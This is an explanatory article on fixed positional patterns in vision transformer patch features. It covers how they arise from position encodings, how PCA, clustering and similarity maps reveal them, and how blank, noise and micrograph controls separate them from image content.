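# Image-independent positional patterns in the patch features of vision transformers

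## Patch features, position encodings and the claim to be tested

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers or more, for each one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, introduced the design by applying the transformer, by then the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Engineers now use the patch vectors to segment images, estimate depth, match objects between photographs and guide robots, often without training the network further. For most of these uses, they want each vector to encode what its patch shows. However, part of the vector appears to encode where the patch lies, and across an image this part can form ramps, stripes or grids that stay in place when the image changes.

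### From pixels to patch features

A square image 518 pixels on a side, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields a grid of 37 by 37, or 1,369 patches. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used these sizes in the last stage of training. Each patch holds 196 pixels in three colours, which makes 588 numbers. A learned matrix, the same one for every patch, turns these numbers into a vector called the patch embedding. Its length is 384 in the "small" version of the model, 768 in "base" and 1,024 in "large". One more vector, the class token, is added to the sequence of patch embeddings. It belongs to no patch, and its final value usually serves as the summary of the whole image.

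The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a base model and 24 in a large one. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, learned matrices turn each incoming vector into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of patch A's query with patch B's key gives a score for how much A should draw on B. A function called softmax turns A's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and A receives the weighted sum of all the values. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The other part is a small network that processes each vector separately. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector rather than replacing it, so whatever enters the first layer has a direct path to the output of the last.

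At the end there are still 1,369 vectors, one for each patch of the original grid. Each vector is called a patch feature, and the patch features of one image, arranged in the original 37 by 37 grid, form its feature map. A single channel, such as the 200th number of every patch feature, can be viewed as a greyscale picture of 37 by 37 pixels. The simplest example of an image-independent positional pattern is a channel that gets steadily brighter from left to right regardless of the photograph.

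### Why the network needs to know where a patch lies

The layers just described do not use a patch's location. Suppose we swap the patch in the top left corner with one from the middle before the first layer. Each patch's query, key and value stay the same because they are computed from that patch's vector alone. The scores between patches therefore stay the same too, and the order of the terms in a weighted sum does not matter. The two patches get the same outputs as before, in their new places, and the same holds for every later layer. Two identical patches of blue sky would get identical features wherever they were, and shuffling the 1,369 patches would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, call this permutation invariance, although strictly the outputs move along with the patches. Convolutional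 networks, the older standard in computer vision, do not have this problem because each of their layers combines neighbouring pixels.

A vision transformer has to get the information from somewhere, and whatever supplies it is the position encoding. Four options matter here.

The original position encoding method adds a vector to each patch embedding once, before the first layer. In the learned version, each grid location has its own vector, which is the same for all images and is trained with the rest of the network. The sinusoidal version uses fixed sines and cosines of the row and column numbers at a range of wavelengths. The learned vectors only fit the grid size they were trained on, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate between them when the image is larger.

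Rotary encoding, or RoPE, changes the queries and keys in every attention layer instead of adding anything to the patch vectors. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the positions of the two patches only through the offset between them. For images, the axial form of RoPE uses the horizontal and vertical coordinates to rotate different pairs. *A Circular Argument* (2025) contrasts this form with a mixed one.

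ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, changes the attention scores directly. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) introduced it for text in *Train Short, Test Long*. It subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two words, with a steeper slope in some heads than in others. For images, the penalty depends on distance across the patch grid instead.

The last option is to use no position encoding, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues included in their comparisons under the name "bag of patches". The network must then determine what belongs together from the contents of the patches alone.

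Unlike added position vectors, RoPE and ALiBi leave the values in attention unchanged. Press and colleagues point out that the output of an attention layer therefore contains no explicit position information. This makes it reasonable to expect features without absolute location, but does not guarantee them, because a patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, and a network can in principle work out from that where the edge is.

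### The models and what they learn from

Six families of models come up again and again, and they differ mainly in what their training rewards.

DINO (2021) learns from unlabelled images by self-distillation. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the student's summary towards the teacher's. The teacher is a running average of past versions of the student. DINOv2 keeps this objective and adds a patch-level one, which hides some of the student's patches and trains the student to predict the teacher's outputs for them. The teacher receives the full crop. Most of DINOv2's training uses 224-pixel crops, which give a 16-by-16 grid of patches, and a short final phase uses 518-pixel crops.

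Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the recipe up to 6.7 billion parameters. They used patches 16 pixels wide instead of 14 and replaced the learned vectors with RoPE, using coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image. During training, these coordinates are randomly stretched or shrunk by up to a factor of two. This jitter is meant to make the model robust to changes of resolution, scale and aspect ratio. The paper also mentions a regularization technique meant to avoid positional artifacts. A further objective, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image close to those in an earlier version of the model.

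The masked autoencoder (MAE) also learns without labels, but it does so by hiding patches of an image and training the network to reconstruct their pixels. CLIP learns from captioned images and is trained to match each image's vector to the vector of its own caption rather than to those of other captions. DeiT and its successor DeiT-III learn the most traditional task, predicting the class label that a person has given to each image.

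For patch features, the important difference between training methods is where the loss applies. DINO, CLIP and DeiT apply it only to an output for the whole image, so their patch features affect the loss only through that output. The training objectives of MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3 include a loss on individual patches. The models' position encodings don't follow the same division. DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, DeiT and MAE all add position vectors at the input, and only DINOv3 uses RoPE. None of the standard releases uses ALiBi or omits position encoding, but researchers have trained or retrained such versions for comparison. Comparing DINOv2 directly with DINOv3 can't isolate the effect of the encoding, because patch size, data, model size and objective also changed.

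### The claim

Stated exactly, the claim is that a patch feature is a sum of three terms:

*patch feature = overall average + positional component + content residual*

The overall average is the mean of all patch features, over all locations and many images. The positional component of a location is the average feature at that location over many images, minus the overall average. The content residual is what remains of a patch feature after subtracting both, and it differs from image to image. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives this split, which is also the starting point for computing the fraction of variance each term carries.

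Suppose one channel averages 0.2 over all images and positions, and 0.7 over all images in the top left corner. Its positional component there is 0.5. If the channel's value in that corner is 0.6 for one photograph, the content residual is −0.1.

This equation holds for any collection of vectors on a grid, even random numbers, because the last term absorbs whatever the other two miss. The testable claim is that the middle term differs from zero by more than chance and that the network produces it. High-norm outliers, which are abnormally long patch features that usually sit in plain background, are a separate phenomenon. Their location changes with the image, so averaging over many images mostly smooths them out.

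The name "content residual" is slightly inaccurate, because the residual holds everything that varies with the image, including any effect of position that is strong in one image and weak in another. For this reason, *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) splits the feature into three terms: one for meaning, which should stay with an object wherever it is in the frame; one for location alone; and one for the interaction between the two. This split is closer to what people would like to know, but computing it requires an optimization over many shifted and resized views of the same image rather than simple averages. "Position" may therefore be a different quantity in different papers.

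### How people came to notice it

Image classification hides the effect. Some classifiers average all the patch features of an image, which removes the positional components exactly, because they are defined to average to zero over the whole grid. The components may not cancel in classifiers that use the class token, but these classifiers still work with one vector per image and never compare locations. Yang and colleagues remark that classification accuracy does not simply reflect the artifacts they describe.

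The positional component causes more trouble in dense uses, which need a separate answer for each patch. In matching, for example, a program searches one photograph for the patch that best fits a given patch in another, usually by a dot product. When both patches come from the same location, the product includes the positional component multiplied by itself, which is never negative and is unrelated to the content of either picture. This term matters more when the two patches contain less to compare. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in *INSID3* while working on in-context segmentation, where a program uses a single annotated example to determine what to outline in a new image. By November 2026, *DINO-KNN* (2026), a method for the same kind of task, treated the location term as a known property of DINOv3 and removed it before making any comparisons.

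The problem also arises in materials science, where researchers often segment electron microscope images by labelling a few spots by hand and training a small classifier to label the rest. If the features contain location, the classifier can learn to recognise the left side of the image instead of pores. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is especially damaging in materials images because a cross-section of battery material, for example, typically has no centre or preferred direction, so a rule that depends on location is often wrong.

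### Existence, size and harm

Papers on the subject tend to run three questions together, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Photographs tend to have sky at the top and the subject near the middle, so features averaged over them would differ by location even in a network without any position encoding. Such differences are therefore not enough to show that the location term exists. The test has to use images without such a layout or rule out its effect in some other way.

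The size of the positional component depends on how it is measured. The positional share is the fraction of the total feature variance that this component accounts for, while a positional probe is a regression that predicts a patch's coordinates from its feature. Suppose a feature has 384 channels with equal variance, of which one is a perfect left-to-right ramp and the other 383 are unrelated to location. The probe would predict the horizontal coordinate perfectly, but the ramp would hold only 1/384 of the variance, about 0.26%, so reporting either result alone would be misleading.

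Whether a positional pattern is harmful depends on the task, however large the pattern is. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automatic microscope operator, says that positional information could be useful in natural images but is harmful in micrographs. Cuttano and colleagues remove it when they match patches across images but keep it when they group patches within one image, where nearness is some evidence that two patches belong together. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), an early study of DINO's patch features, deliberately uses positional information to match points between images. All the points on an animal's tail look alike, so the method takes features from the middle layers, as a compromise between position and meaning, to match each point to the right one on another animal's tail.

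## Seeing the patterns with PCA, clustering and similarity maps

Nobody can look at 384 or 1,024 channels at once, so researchers reduce a feature map to a single picture, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), k-means clustering or a similarity map. Each method discards different information, so a pattern that is obvious in one picture may be missing from another.

### PCA: three directions shown as colours

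PCA finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For one image with 1,369 patch features of 384 numbers each, the steps are:

1. Subtract the image's mean patch feature from every patch feature.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, a 384-by-384 table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors and sort them by eigenvalue, which is the variance along each one. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second has the most variance of all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These are the principal components.
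4. Take the dot product of each centred feature with the first three components, which gives three numbers per patch.
5. Stretch each set of numbers to run from 0 to 1, and use the three sets as the red, green and blue of a picture.

Patches with similar colours have similar features along these three directions. A left-to-right ramp appears as a gradual change of colour across the picture, whatever the photograph shows.

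The choice of colours is arbitrary. Each of the three components can point either way, which gives eight combinations of signs, and the components can be assigned to three colours in six ways. Siméoni and colleagues tried all 48 versions for their DINOv3 pictures and published the one they found "visually most compelling".

The stretching in step 5 matters more, because it removes all information about each component's share of the variance. A component with 2% of the variance fills the same range of red as one with 40%, so a vivid ramp may account for little of the variance in the features. Conversely, as Pawlowsky and colleagues point out, a pattern missing from the first three components may still be in the features, with too little variance to appear in the picture.

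PCA components can be fitted separately to each image, as Pawlowsky and colleagues did, or once to patches pooled from many images. Pooling tends to favour positional patterns, because a dog adds variance only in the images that contain one, while a positional ramp adds variance along the same direction in every image. The project page for *DVT*, by Yang and colleagues, shows an example using images from the DAVIS video dataset. The first three pooled components of DINOv2 mainly showed positional patterns. The fifth was the most informative about the object in the picture, but it was noisy.

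Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, pooled patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each component, they mapped how often the patches at each location had a value above zero across many images. In models that learn by predicting hidden patches, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, the maps of some leading components divided the image into left and right or top and bottom. These averages are better evidence than a single picture because they do not depend on a well-chosen photograph. However, counting only whether values are above zero makes a gradual change across the image look more like two separate halves.

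Scaling the channels before PCA can make a ramp disappear from the picture. Suppose four channels contain the same ramp, each with a variance of 25, and forty other channels contain the same contrast between object and background, each with a variance of 1. The ramp's component then has a variance of 100 and the object's has 40, so the ramp comes first. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation gives every channel a variance of 1, so the ramp's component falls to 4 while the object's stays at 40. A few more contrasts like the object's would push the ramp out of the first three components, although a classifier could still use it. Pawlowsky and colleagues saw fainter positional patterns in their pictures after scaling, especially for micrographs.

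The choice of images also matters. Siméoni and colleagues compared PCA pictures from several models and judged DINOv3's features sharper and much less noisy than DINOv2's. Pawlowsky and colleagues, who used satellite and electron microscope images as well as photographs of dogs, concluded that DINOv3's features looked more positional than DINOv2's. Both findings can be right, because a smooth positional ramp does not look like noise, and the strong contrasts of an ordinary photograph can hide the ramp.

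A gradient in a PCA picture can also come from the photograph itself. When Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with ALiBi, most of the gradients faded, but the PCA picture of a dog photograph kept a vertical gradient. They attribute this gradient to depth of field, the change in sharpness between near and far parts of the scene.

### K-means: a ramp becomes bands

K-means divides the patches into a chosen number of groups, *k*. The program places *k* centres among the patch features, assigns each patch to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its patches. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing, then draws each group in its own colour. The result depends on where the centres start, so programs usually try several starts and keep the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between patches and their centres. Pawlowsky and colleagues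 used 15 starts and all 384 channels, each scaled to the same variance.

On a photograph of an animal, the groups often correspond to regions such as the head, body and background. On a micrograph of a uniform material, k-means still returns *k* groups. If the features contain a strong ramp, cutting it into bands may reduce the total distance more than separating the materials would. The picture then shows sharp borders where the features change only gradually, and a gradient from centre to edge appears as a disc inside a ring.

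Pawlowsky and colleagues found such splits in a micrograph of a eutectic alloy, a metal that solidifies into a fine mixture of two phases. DINOv2's features divided such images vertically or radially, while the ALiBi version gave uniform results. The channels had been scaled beforehand, so scaling does not reliably prevent these splits, even though it makes the PCA picture look cleaner. The researchers say they chose these examples to demonstrate the problem, and that DINOv2's clusters on varied natural images are generally good. The examples therefore show that k-means can split an image by location, but not how often this happens.

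Yang and colleagues reported a different problem on ordinary photographs. Their clusters were noisy and split patches of the same object into different groups, but became more coherent after they removed the estimated artifacts.

### Similarity maps: one patch against the rest

A similarity map shows, at each patch's location, the cosine similarity between that patch's feature and the feature of one chosen patch, the query. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Unlike a PCA picture, the map uses all the channels, but it compares patches only with the query.

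Ideally, a query patch on a dog's ear would have high similarity to patches on both ears and to few others. Yang and colleagues used the central patch as the query and found that artifacts made the similarities less reliable.

A bright area around the query is weak evidence of a positional pattern, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. *AutoRASOR* reduces this problem by averaging the maps of 45 micrographs, once with a query at the edge and once with a query in the centre, which blurs out individual grains and pores. In DINOv3, patches near the edge still resembled the edge query, and patches near the centre resembled the central one. Adjacent patches of a texture also tend to look alike, which could explain a small bright spot, but less easily one that spreads far across the image. Cuttano and colleagues took the query from a different image, so it had no neighbours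 among the patches it was compared with.

### The forms and how to tell them apart

The patterns take simple forms such as gradients, grids and stripes. Pawlowsky and colleagues found individual channels of DINOv2 with diagonal or radial (centre-to-edge) gradients that appeared for both a satellite photograph and a micrograph of a nickel alloy. Yang and colleagues described grid-like artifacts in DINOv2, DeiT-III, CLIP and EVA02, a model trained to predict CLIP's patch features from partly hidden images. Pawlowsky and colleagues also saw stripes, which alternate in one direction only, when they gave their ALiBi model a blank image.

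A two-dimensional Fourier transform can replace these visual judgments with numbers. The first step is to compute the positional component of one channel, *m(x, y)*. On a grid of 32 by 32 patches, the transform is

*F(u, v) = Σ m(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux + vy)/32)*,

where the sum runs over all locations. Here *u* counts cycles from left to right and *v* counts cycles from top to bottom. The squared size of *F(u, v)*, called the power, is proportional to the variance at that pair of frequencies.

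| Form | On the patch grid | Where the power lies |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right ramp | Steady change from one side to the other | On the horizontal axis, mostly at one cycle |
| Radial gradient | Steady change from centre to edge | At the lowest frequencies in both directions |
| Vertical stripes, repeating every four patches | Alternation from left to right only | Two peaks, at *u* = ±8 and *v* = 0 |
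| Grid, repeating every four patches both ways | Alternation in both directions | For a checkered pattern, four peaks at *u* = ±8, *v* = ±8 |

A straight ramp has about 61% of its variance at one cycle, 15% at two, and the rest at higher frequencies. The variance spreads out because the transform treats the grid's right edge as joined to its left edge, where the ramp's value jumps. About 1% of the variance falls at eight cycles, which is enough to hide faint stripes. Fitting a plane to the map and subtracting it before applying the transform avoids this problem.

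A diagonal ramp and a radial gradient can also be hard to tell apart from power alone, since both have low frequencies along both axes. We can separate them by phase, which describes where the waves rise and fall, because a half-turn about the centre flips the sign of the ramp but leaves the radial gradient unchanged.

### How the form changes with depth

Yang and colleagues drew the patterns at every layer of DINOv2. The patterns appeared to shift from mainly low-frequency in the shallow layers, varying slowly across the image, to mainly high-frequency in the deep layers, alternating over a few patches. The change looked similar in models from small to large. They judged the frequencies by eye rather than measuring spectra, and what they saw may depend on which components the pictures showed.

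Later work suggests that the slowly varying patterns do not disappear. In DINOv2's final features, Pawlowsky and colleagues found gradients in single channels, and Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found left-right and top-bottom splits. Some channels can contain a grid while others contain a ramp, and a picture of three principal components will mostly show whichever has more variance. A Fourier transform at each layer, with the power summed over all channels, would show whether the grid replaces the ramp or only makes it harder to see.

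For DINOv3, *AutoRASOR* compares layers 5, 7, 9, 11 and 12 of a 12-layer model. The glow around the edge and centre queries is stronger in the later layers. This finding is about the pattern's strength, not its form, but it means an earlier layer may be better for micrographs.

### High-norm outliers and registers

High-norm outliers can distort the same pictures. The norm of a vector is its length, and a map of the norms usually shows these outliers as a few isolated bright patches. If 27 of 1,369 patches, or 2%, lie five times as far from the average as the others, they account for a third of the total variance. If they all lie in the same direction, they may determine the first PCA component. Unlike a grid or ramp, these outliers move when the photograph changes.

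Timothée Darcet and colleagues described the outliers in 2023. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), they found norms above 150 in DINOv2, whereas all the norms in DINO were below 100. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that about 2% of DINOv2's patches are outliers. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks overwrite redundant background patches with information about the whole image. To give the network somewhere else to work, they added registers, which are extra vectors that pass through the layers with the patches but belong to no location. They discarded the registers at the end.

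Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and confirmed much of this account for the largest DINOv2 model. A linear classifier identified the exact grid location of 45% of ordinary patches but only 8% of outliers. A classifier given a single patch feature recognised the subject of the whole image from 50% of ordinary patches and 68% of outliers. High-norm outliers therefore tend to contain less information about location than their neighbours, whereas a positional pattern consists of such information.

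Later work has challenged other parts of the 2023 account. It tied the outliers to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in smaller versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They also found that patches receiving unusually strong attention need not have large norms.

Artifacts can even have unusually small norms. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found small-norm artifacts in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, but large-norm ones in DINOv2. The OpenCLIP result seems to conflict with the work of Baxevanakis and colleagues, who found many high-norm patches in its base model. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or measured the norms at different points in the network.

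Research since 2025 has also questioned what registers do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and shows that editing those neurons' activity can imitate registers without retraining. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that a large norm is only a symptom. They measured how often the patch most similar to the summary of the whole image lay within a box drawn around the main object. It did in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained on labels, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. Adding registers to the transformer removed the large norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. They conclude that the transformer uses background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image, with or without registers.

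Registers do not remove positional patterns either. The *DVT* page reports weaker but still visible artifacts in DINOv2 models with registers, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found their gradients in a small DINOv2 model that already had registers. Yang and colleagues also saw artifacts without extreme norms in small and base models.

These artifacts may not all stay in place. Chen and colleagues say that the assumption of fixed artifacts mostly holds for DINOv2 but fails for CLIP. Part of their evidence is that Yang and colleagues' denoiser, which estimates a fixed pattern, helped DINOv2 more consistently than several versions of CLIP. This evidence is indirect because a denoiser can fail for other reasons, but it makes CLIP's grid a less certain example of a positional pattern than DINOv2's.

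## Checking that the pattern does not come from the images

The positional component is an average over many images, so it includes the effects of anything that photographers do consistently. Suppose a network has no position encoding, and one of its channels is 1 for a patch of sky and 0 for everything else. If 40% of photographs have sky at a given spot in the top row and 2% have it in the bottom row, the channel's average falls from 0.40 at the top to 0.02 at the bottom. Adding more photographs will not remove this vertical ramp. A channel that responds to faces or animals would have a higher average in the middle of the frame for the same reason.

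Smooth vertical and radial patterns most need a control, because the composition of photographs could also produce them. Composition is a less convincing explanation for left-right differences, since photographers have no strong reason to prefer one side, and for patterns that repeat every few patches, since nothing in an ordinary scene repeats that way. To control for image content, researchers have removed it, used pictures that look much the same all over, and changed the content while keeping the patch grid in place.

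### Blank images and noise

The simplest control is an image of zeros. Every patch embedding is then the same vector, so a network without position encoding would return the same feature at all 1,369 locations. Any difference between locations must come from the position encoding or from rounding errors.

Yang and colleagues fed zeros to several pretrained models and plotted the feature maps of all 12 layers next to the maps for a photograph of a cat. In DINOv2, the patterns in the cat maps closely resembled those in the zero-input maps. The researchers judged this by eye and did not report a correlation between the two sets of maps.

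A blank image is an extremely sensitive test because it has no content, so even a tiny effect of location accounts for all the variance, and a PCA picture stretches it to full colour. For example, Pawlowsky and colleagues saw stripes when they gave their ALiBi model a blank image, but no structure when they gave it random noise. They suspected that rounding errors were building up from layer to layer, and the stripes disappeared when they added small random numbers to the distances that ALiBi uses. The original DINOv2 kept more of its structure when they disturbed its position vectors in a similar way, and it also produced structure for noise. A pattern on a blank image may therefore be real but far too small to matter.

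Noise is a harder test because the network also responds to the random detail, which can obscure the effect of location. In white noise, each pixel is independent, so the patches differ but the image has no layout. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed such images to DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They mostly studied the keys of the last attention layer instead of the patch features, because programs that find objects without training often compare keys.

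Moran's *I* measures how smoothly each principal component of the keys varies across patches. It is the average product of neighbouring patches' values divided by the average squared value, and is about 0 for values scattered at random and close to 1 for a smooth map. The leading components of the base DINOv3 model were smooth waves, with a Moran's *I* between 0.96 and 1.00. DINOv2's were a mixture of gradients and patterns aligned with the patch grid, and DINO's were weak gradients mixed with noise.

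Smoothness alone does not establish that a pattern is positional. Attention can average neighbouring patches and turn noise into smooth blobs, which would lie somewhere else in the next noise image. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the response recurs. They used eight noise images and subtracted each image's mean key from its keys, which gave the tables *R₁* to *R₈*. Then they computed

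*κ = ⟨mean of R₁ to R₄, mean of R₅ to R₈⟩ / mean of ‖Rᵢ‖²*.

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and *‖Rᵢ‖²* is the sum of the squared entries of one table. The two halves come from different noise images, so on average only what recurs at the same location contributes to the numerator. *κ* would be 1 if the keys were the same for every noise image and about 0 if they changed completely. For base models, it was 0.20 in DINO, 0.67 in MAE, 0.75 in DINOv2 and 0.96 in DINOv3. Nearly all the variation between DINOv3's keys on a noise image therefore does not depend on the particular noise.

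The researchers also ran TokenCut, an object-finding program, on 50 new noise images. With DINOv3's keys, it drew the same large box along two borders of the image all 50 times. With DINOv2's keys, it drew the same box in the top left 46 times, while DINO's boxes were scattered. Because the noise images had no photographic composition, composition cannot explain the repeated boxes.

### Pictures that look the same all over

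Textures and micrographs have real detail but, ideally, no top, bottom or subject. Pawlowsky and colleagues chose micrographs to exclude skies and sunsets. They took the six most uniform categories, including powders, fibres and nanowires, from a collection of 22,000 electron microscope images and drew 100 images at random. They also used 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of white noise.

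For each image, a positional probe fitted to about 2.5% of the patches predicted the coordinates of the others. With features from the small DINOv2 model, the probe explained 86% of the variance in the coordinates on micrographs, 70% on textures and 89% on noise. Location was therefore easy to read from the features even when the images had little or no layout.

These pictures may not be perfectly uniform, however, because a texture can be lit from one side or recede into the distance. The ALiBi model provides a rough check, because its features should contain little location information except what the image supplies. Its score was slightly below zero on micrographs but 0.26 on textures. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that some of the textures have gradients in colour, contrast or depth, which a probe could use to predict location. The micrographs are therefore the better control.

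Another way to check for uneven lighting is to compute simpler features from the same image. Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper did this in *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025), using older image filters common in microscopy, such as blurs and edge detectors. A PCA picture of a micrograph's vision transformer features had a clear gradient from top to bottom, but the filters' output was uniform. If the gradient had come from uneven brightness, the blurred copies of the image should have contained it too. They then trained a classifier on each set of features, using unevenly placed labels, and only the one trained on transformer features reproduced the gradient in its segmentation. This is a single example, but the comparison checks whether the image is evenly lit instead of assuming it.

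### Changing the content while the grid stays put

When a video camera turns, a pattern that comes from the scene should move across the frame, while one that comes from the patch grid should stay in place. Yang and colleagues compared frames with very different content and found that the artifacts mostly kept their places, with minor variation. This is good evidence that the pattern does not follow particular objects. It is weaker evidence that the pattern does not come from the composition of the images, because the ground usually stays at the bottom of the frame throughout a video.

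Cuttano and colleagues took pairs of unrelated images and compared a feature from the first image with every patch of the second. The feature was either the average over an object or that of one marked point on it. DINOv3's similarity maps were bright on the matching object, as expected, but also at the coordinates that the reference had occupied in the first image. This happened mostly where the second image had plain background, with little content to mask the location term. Image composition is a poor explanation for a match between an object and an empty area. The effect was much weaker when they ran the same test on DINOv2.

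*ElasticDino* (2026) measured how sharply each DINOv2 channel changes from patch to patch in 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, then calculated the rank correlation of these changes between channels and with the photograph itself. In flat regions, the correlation was 0.29 between channels and 0.12 with the photograph. Over the whole image, the correlation between channels was only 0.18. Something other than visible detail therefore makes many channels change together in flat regions. But the test does not show that this happens at the same positions from one photograph to the next. High-norm outliers, which also tend to occur in flat regions, could also contribute to the result.

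Random crops break the link between content and location more thoroughly. Yang and colleagues took 768 views of each photograph, each covering between a tenth and half of it, and flipped about half of them. A dog's ear may be in the top left of one view and the bottom right of another. They then fitted their meaning, location and interaction terms to the features of all the views. The meaning term stays with the ear wherever it appears, while the location term is the same for every view of that photograph. For DINOv2, the location term strongly resembled the zero-input maps. Blank images and ordinary photographs thus led to similar patterns, although the comparison was again visual.

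For DINO and MAE, the same method found mostly smooth patterns, and Yang and colleagues saw very few artifacts in the original feature maps. MAE's *κ* of 0.67 suggests that inspecting the maps cannot rule out a positional component, although *κ* is measured on keys from noise inputs, while the maps show output features from photographs.

Flips alone cannot separate a radial pattern in the network from the effect of photographers putting the subject in the middle. Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper, in *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (2024), shifted and flipped an image, computed the features of each version, undid the shifts and flips in the features, and averaged them. This cancels a left-to-right ramp, but Pawlowsky and colleagues say that it failed to remove patterns that are symmetric about the centre.

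Developers have also used shifts to keep one network from copying another's pattern. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes training a student network to reproduce the features of several teachers. Without a countermeasure, the student learned the teachers' fixed patterns along with the useful features. The developers changed the loss so that the student had no information about the exact positions of the patches it had to match. This makes a pattern that depends on the teacher's grid much harder to predict, but the student can still predict the content from the image.

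Schild and de Melo (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Can't Find Waldo*, keeping the content the same and changing its location. They placed the same picture at different spots on a larger white canvas and compared its features in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The features became more similar in later layers of the model's vision encoder, but clear differences due to position remained. Moving a picture can also change where the patch borders cut it, so some of these differences may not come from the position encoding.

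### Cross-image correlation

The idea behind these comparisons can be turned into a number. Let *zₐ(i)* be the feature of image *a* at location *i*, minus the overall average. For many pairs of different images *a* and *b*, compute two averages:

*same-location score = average of zₐ(i) · z_b(i)*

*different-location score = average of zₐ(i) · z_b(j), with i ≠ j*

Dividing both by the average squared length of *z* puts them on the scale of a correlation.

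In an example with a single channel and four patches in a row, the overall average is zero and the positional component is a ramp.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional component | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Content residual, image A | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Feature, image A | −1 | −3 | −1 | 5 |
| Content residual, image B | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Feature, image B | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 |

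The products at matching locations are 2, 12, −4 and 10, which average 5. The twelve products at different locations average −1.67. Dividing these averages by the average squared feature, 9.5, gives correlations of 0.53 and −0.18. If we remove the ramp and keep only the content residuals, both correlations are zero.

The residuals in this example were chosen to cancel exactly. In real data, they cancel only on average over many pairs of images, which leaves the squared length of the positional component, so the same-location correlation estimates the positional share. The different-location correlation is slightly negative here because the positional components sum to zero over the grid, but with 1,369 patches it would be very close to zero.

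On ordinary photographs, this calculation can pick up patterns from the images, just as a simple average can. If both pictures have sky at the top, their features will correlate there in any network that recognises sky. Random crops help, but sky is still above ground in every upright crop that contains both. Turning some crops upside down fixes this. A stricter method is to shift each picture by a random number of whole patches, wrapping whatever leaves one side around to the other. Each piece of content is then equally likely to be at any location, so a network without position encoding should give the same correlation whether the two locations match or differ. However, the shift creates an artificial seam where the picture's old edges meet.

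The closest published measure is *κ*. Its numerator consists of products at the same location in different noise images, so it is essentially the same-location correlation for noise, computed on keys. Most evidence of this kind for photographs is visual, including Yang and colleagues' cat and video maps and Cuttano and colleagues' similarity maps. Pawlowsky and colleagues ran a numerical test on real images and found that a probe fitted to one micrograph could predict locations in another.

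### Do unusual inputs exaggerate the pattern?

The main objection to blank and noise images is that networks may respond to them abnormally because they are nothing like the training images. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a related problem inside the models. Replacing DINOv3's registers with zeros lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, which suggested that the model depends heavily on what the registers contain. More natural replacements, such as average registers or those of another image, indicated that zeros overstate this dependence. Both zeroed registers and blank images can put a network into a state it never encountered in training, although the two interventions are not equivalent.

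The tests on images give the objection some support. Lin and colleagues counted more than 250 spatially smooth directions in the keys of both base models on a plain grey image, but only 62 in DINOv2 and 13 in DINOv3 on white noise. Pawlowsky and colleagues also found higher probe scores on noise than on textures, and suggest that the bias is either stronger in unfamiliar images or less mixed with real content.

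The positional share can be higher on noise than on photographs even if the positional component is the same on both. Suppose this component has a variance of 1 on every kind of image, while the content has a variance of 0.05 on noise and 1 on photographs. The positional share is then 95% on noise and 50% on photographs. Alternatively, the network might produce a larger positional component for noise than for photographs. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the shares alone, so they would also have to compare the component's absolute size on both kinds of image.

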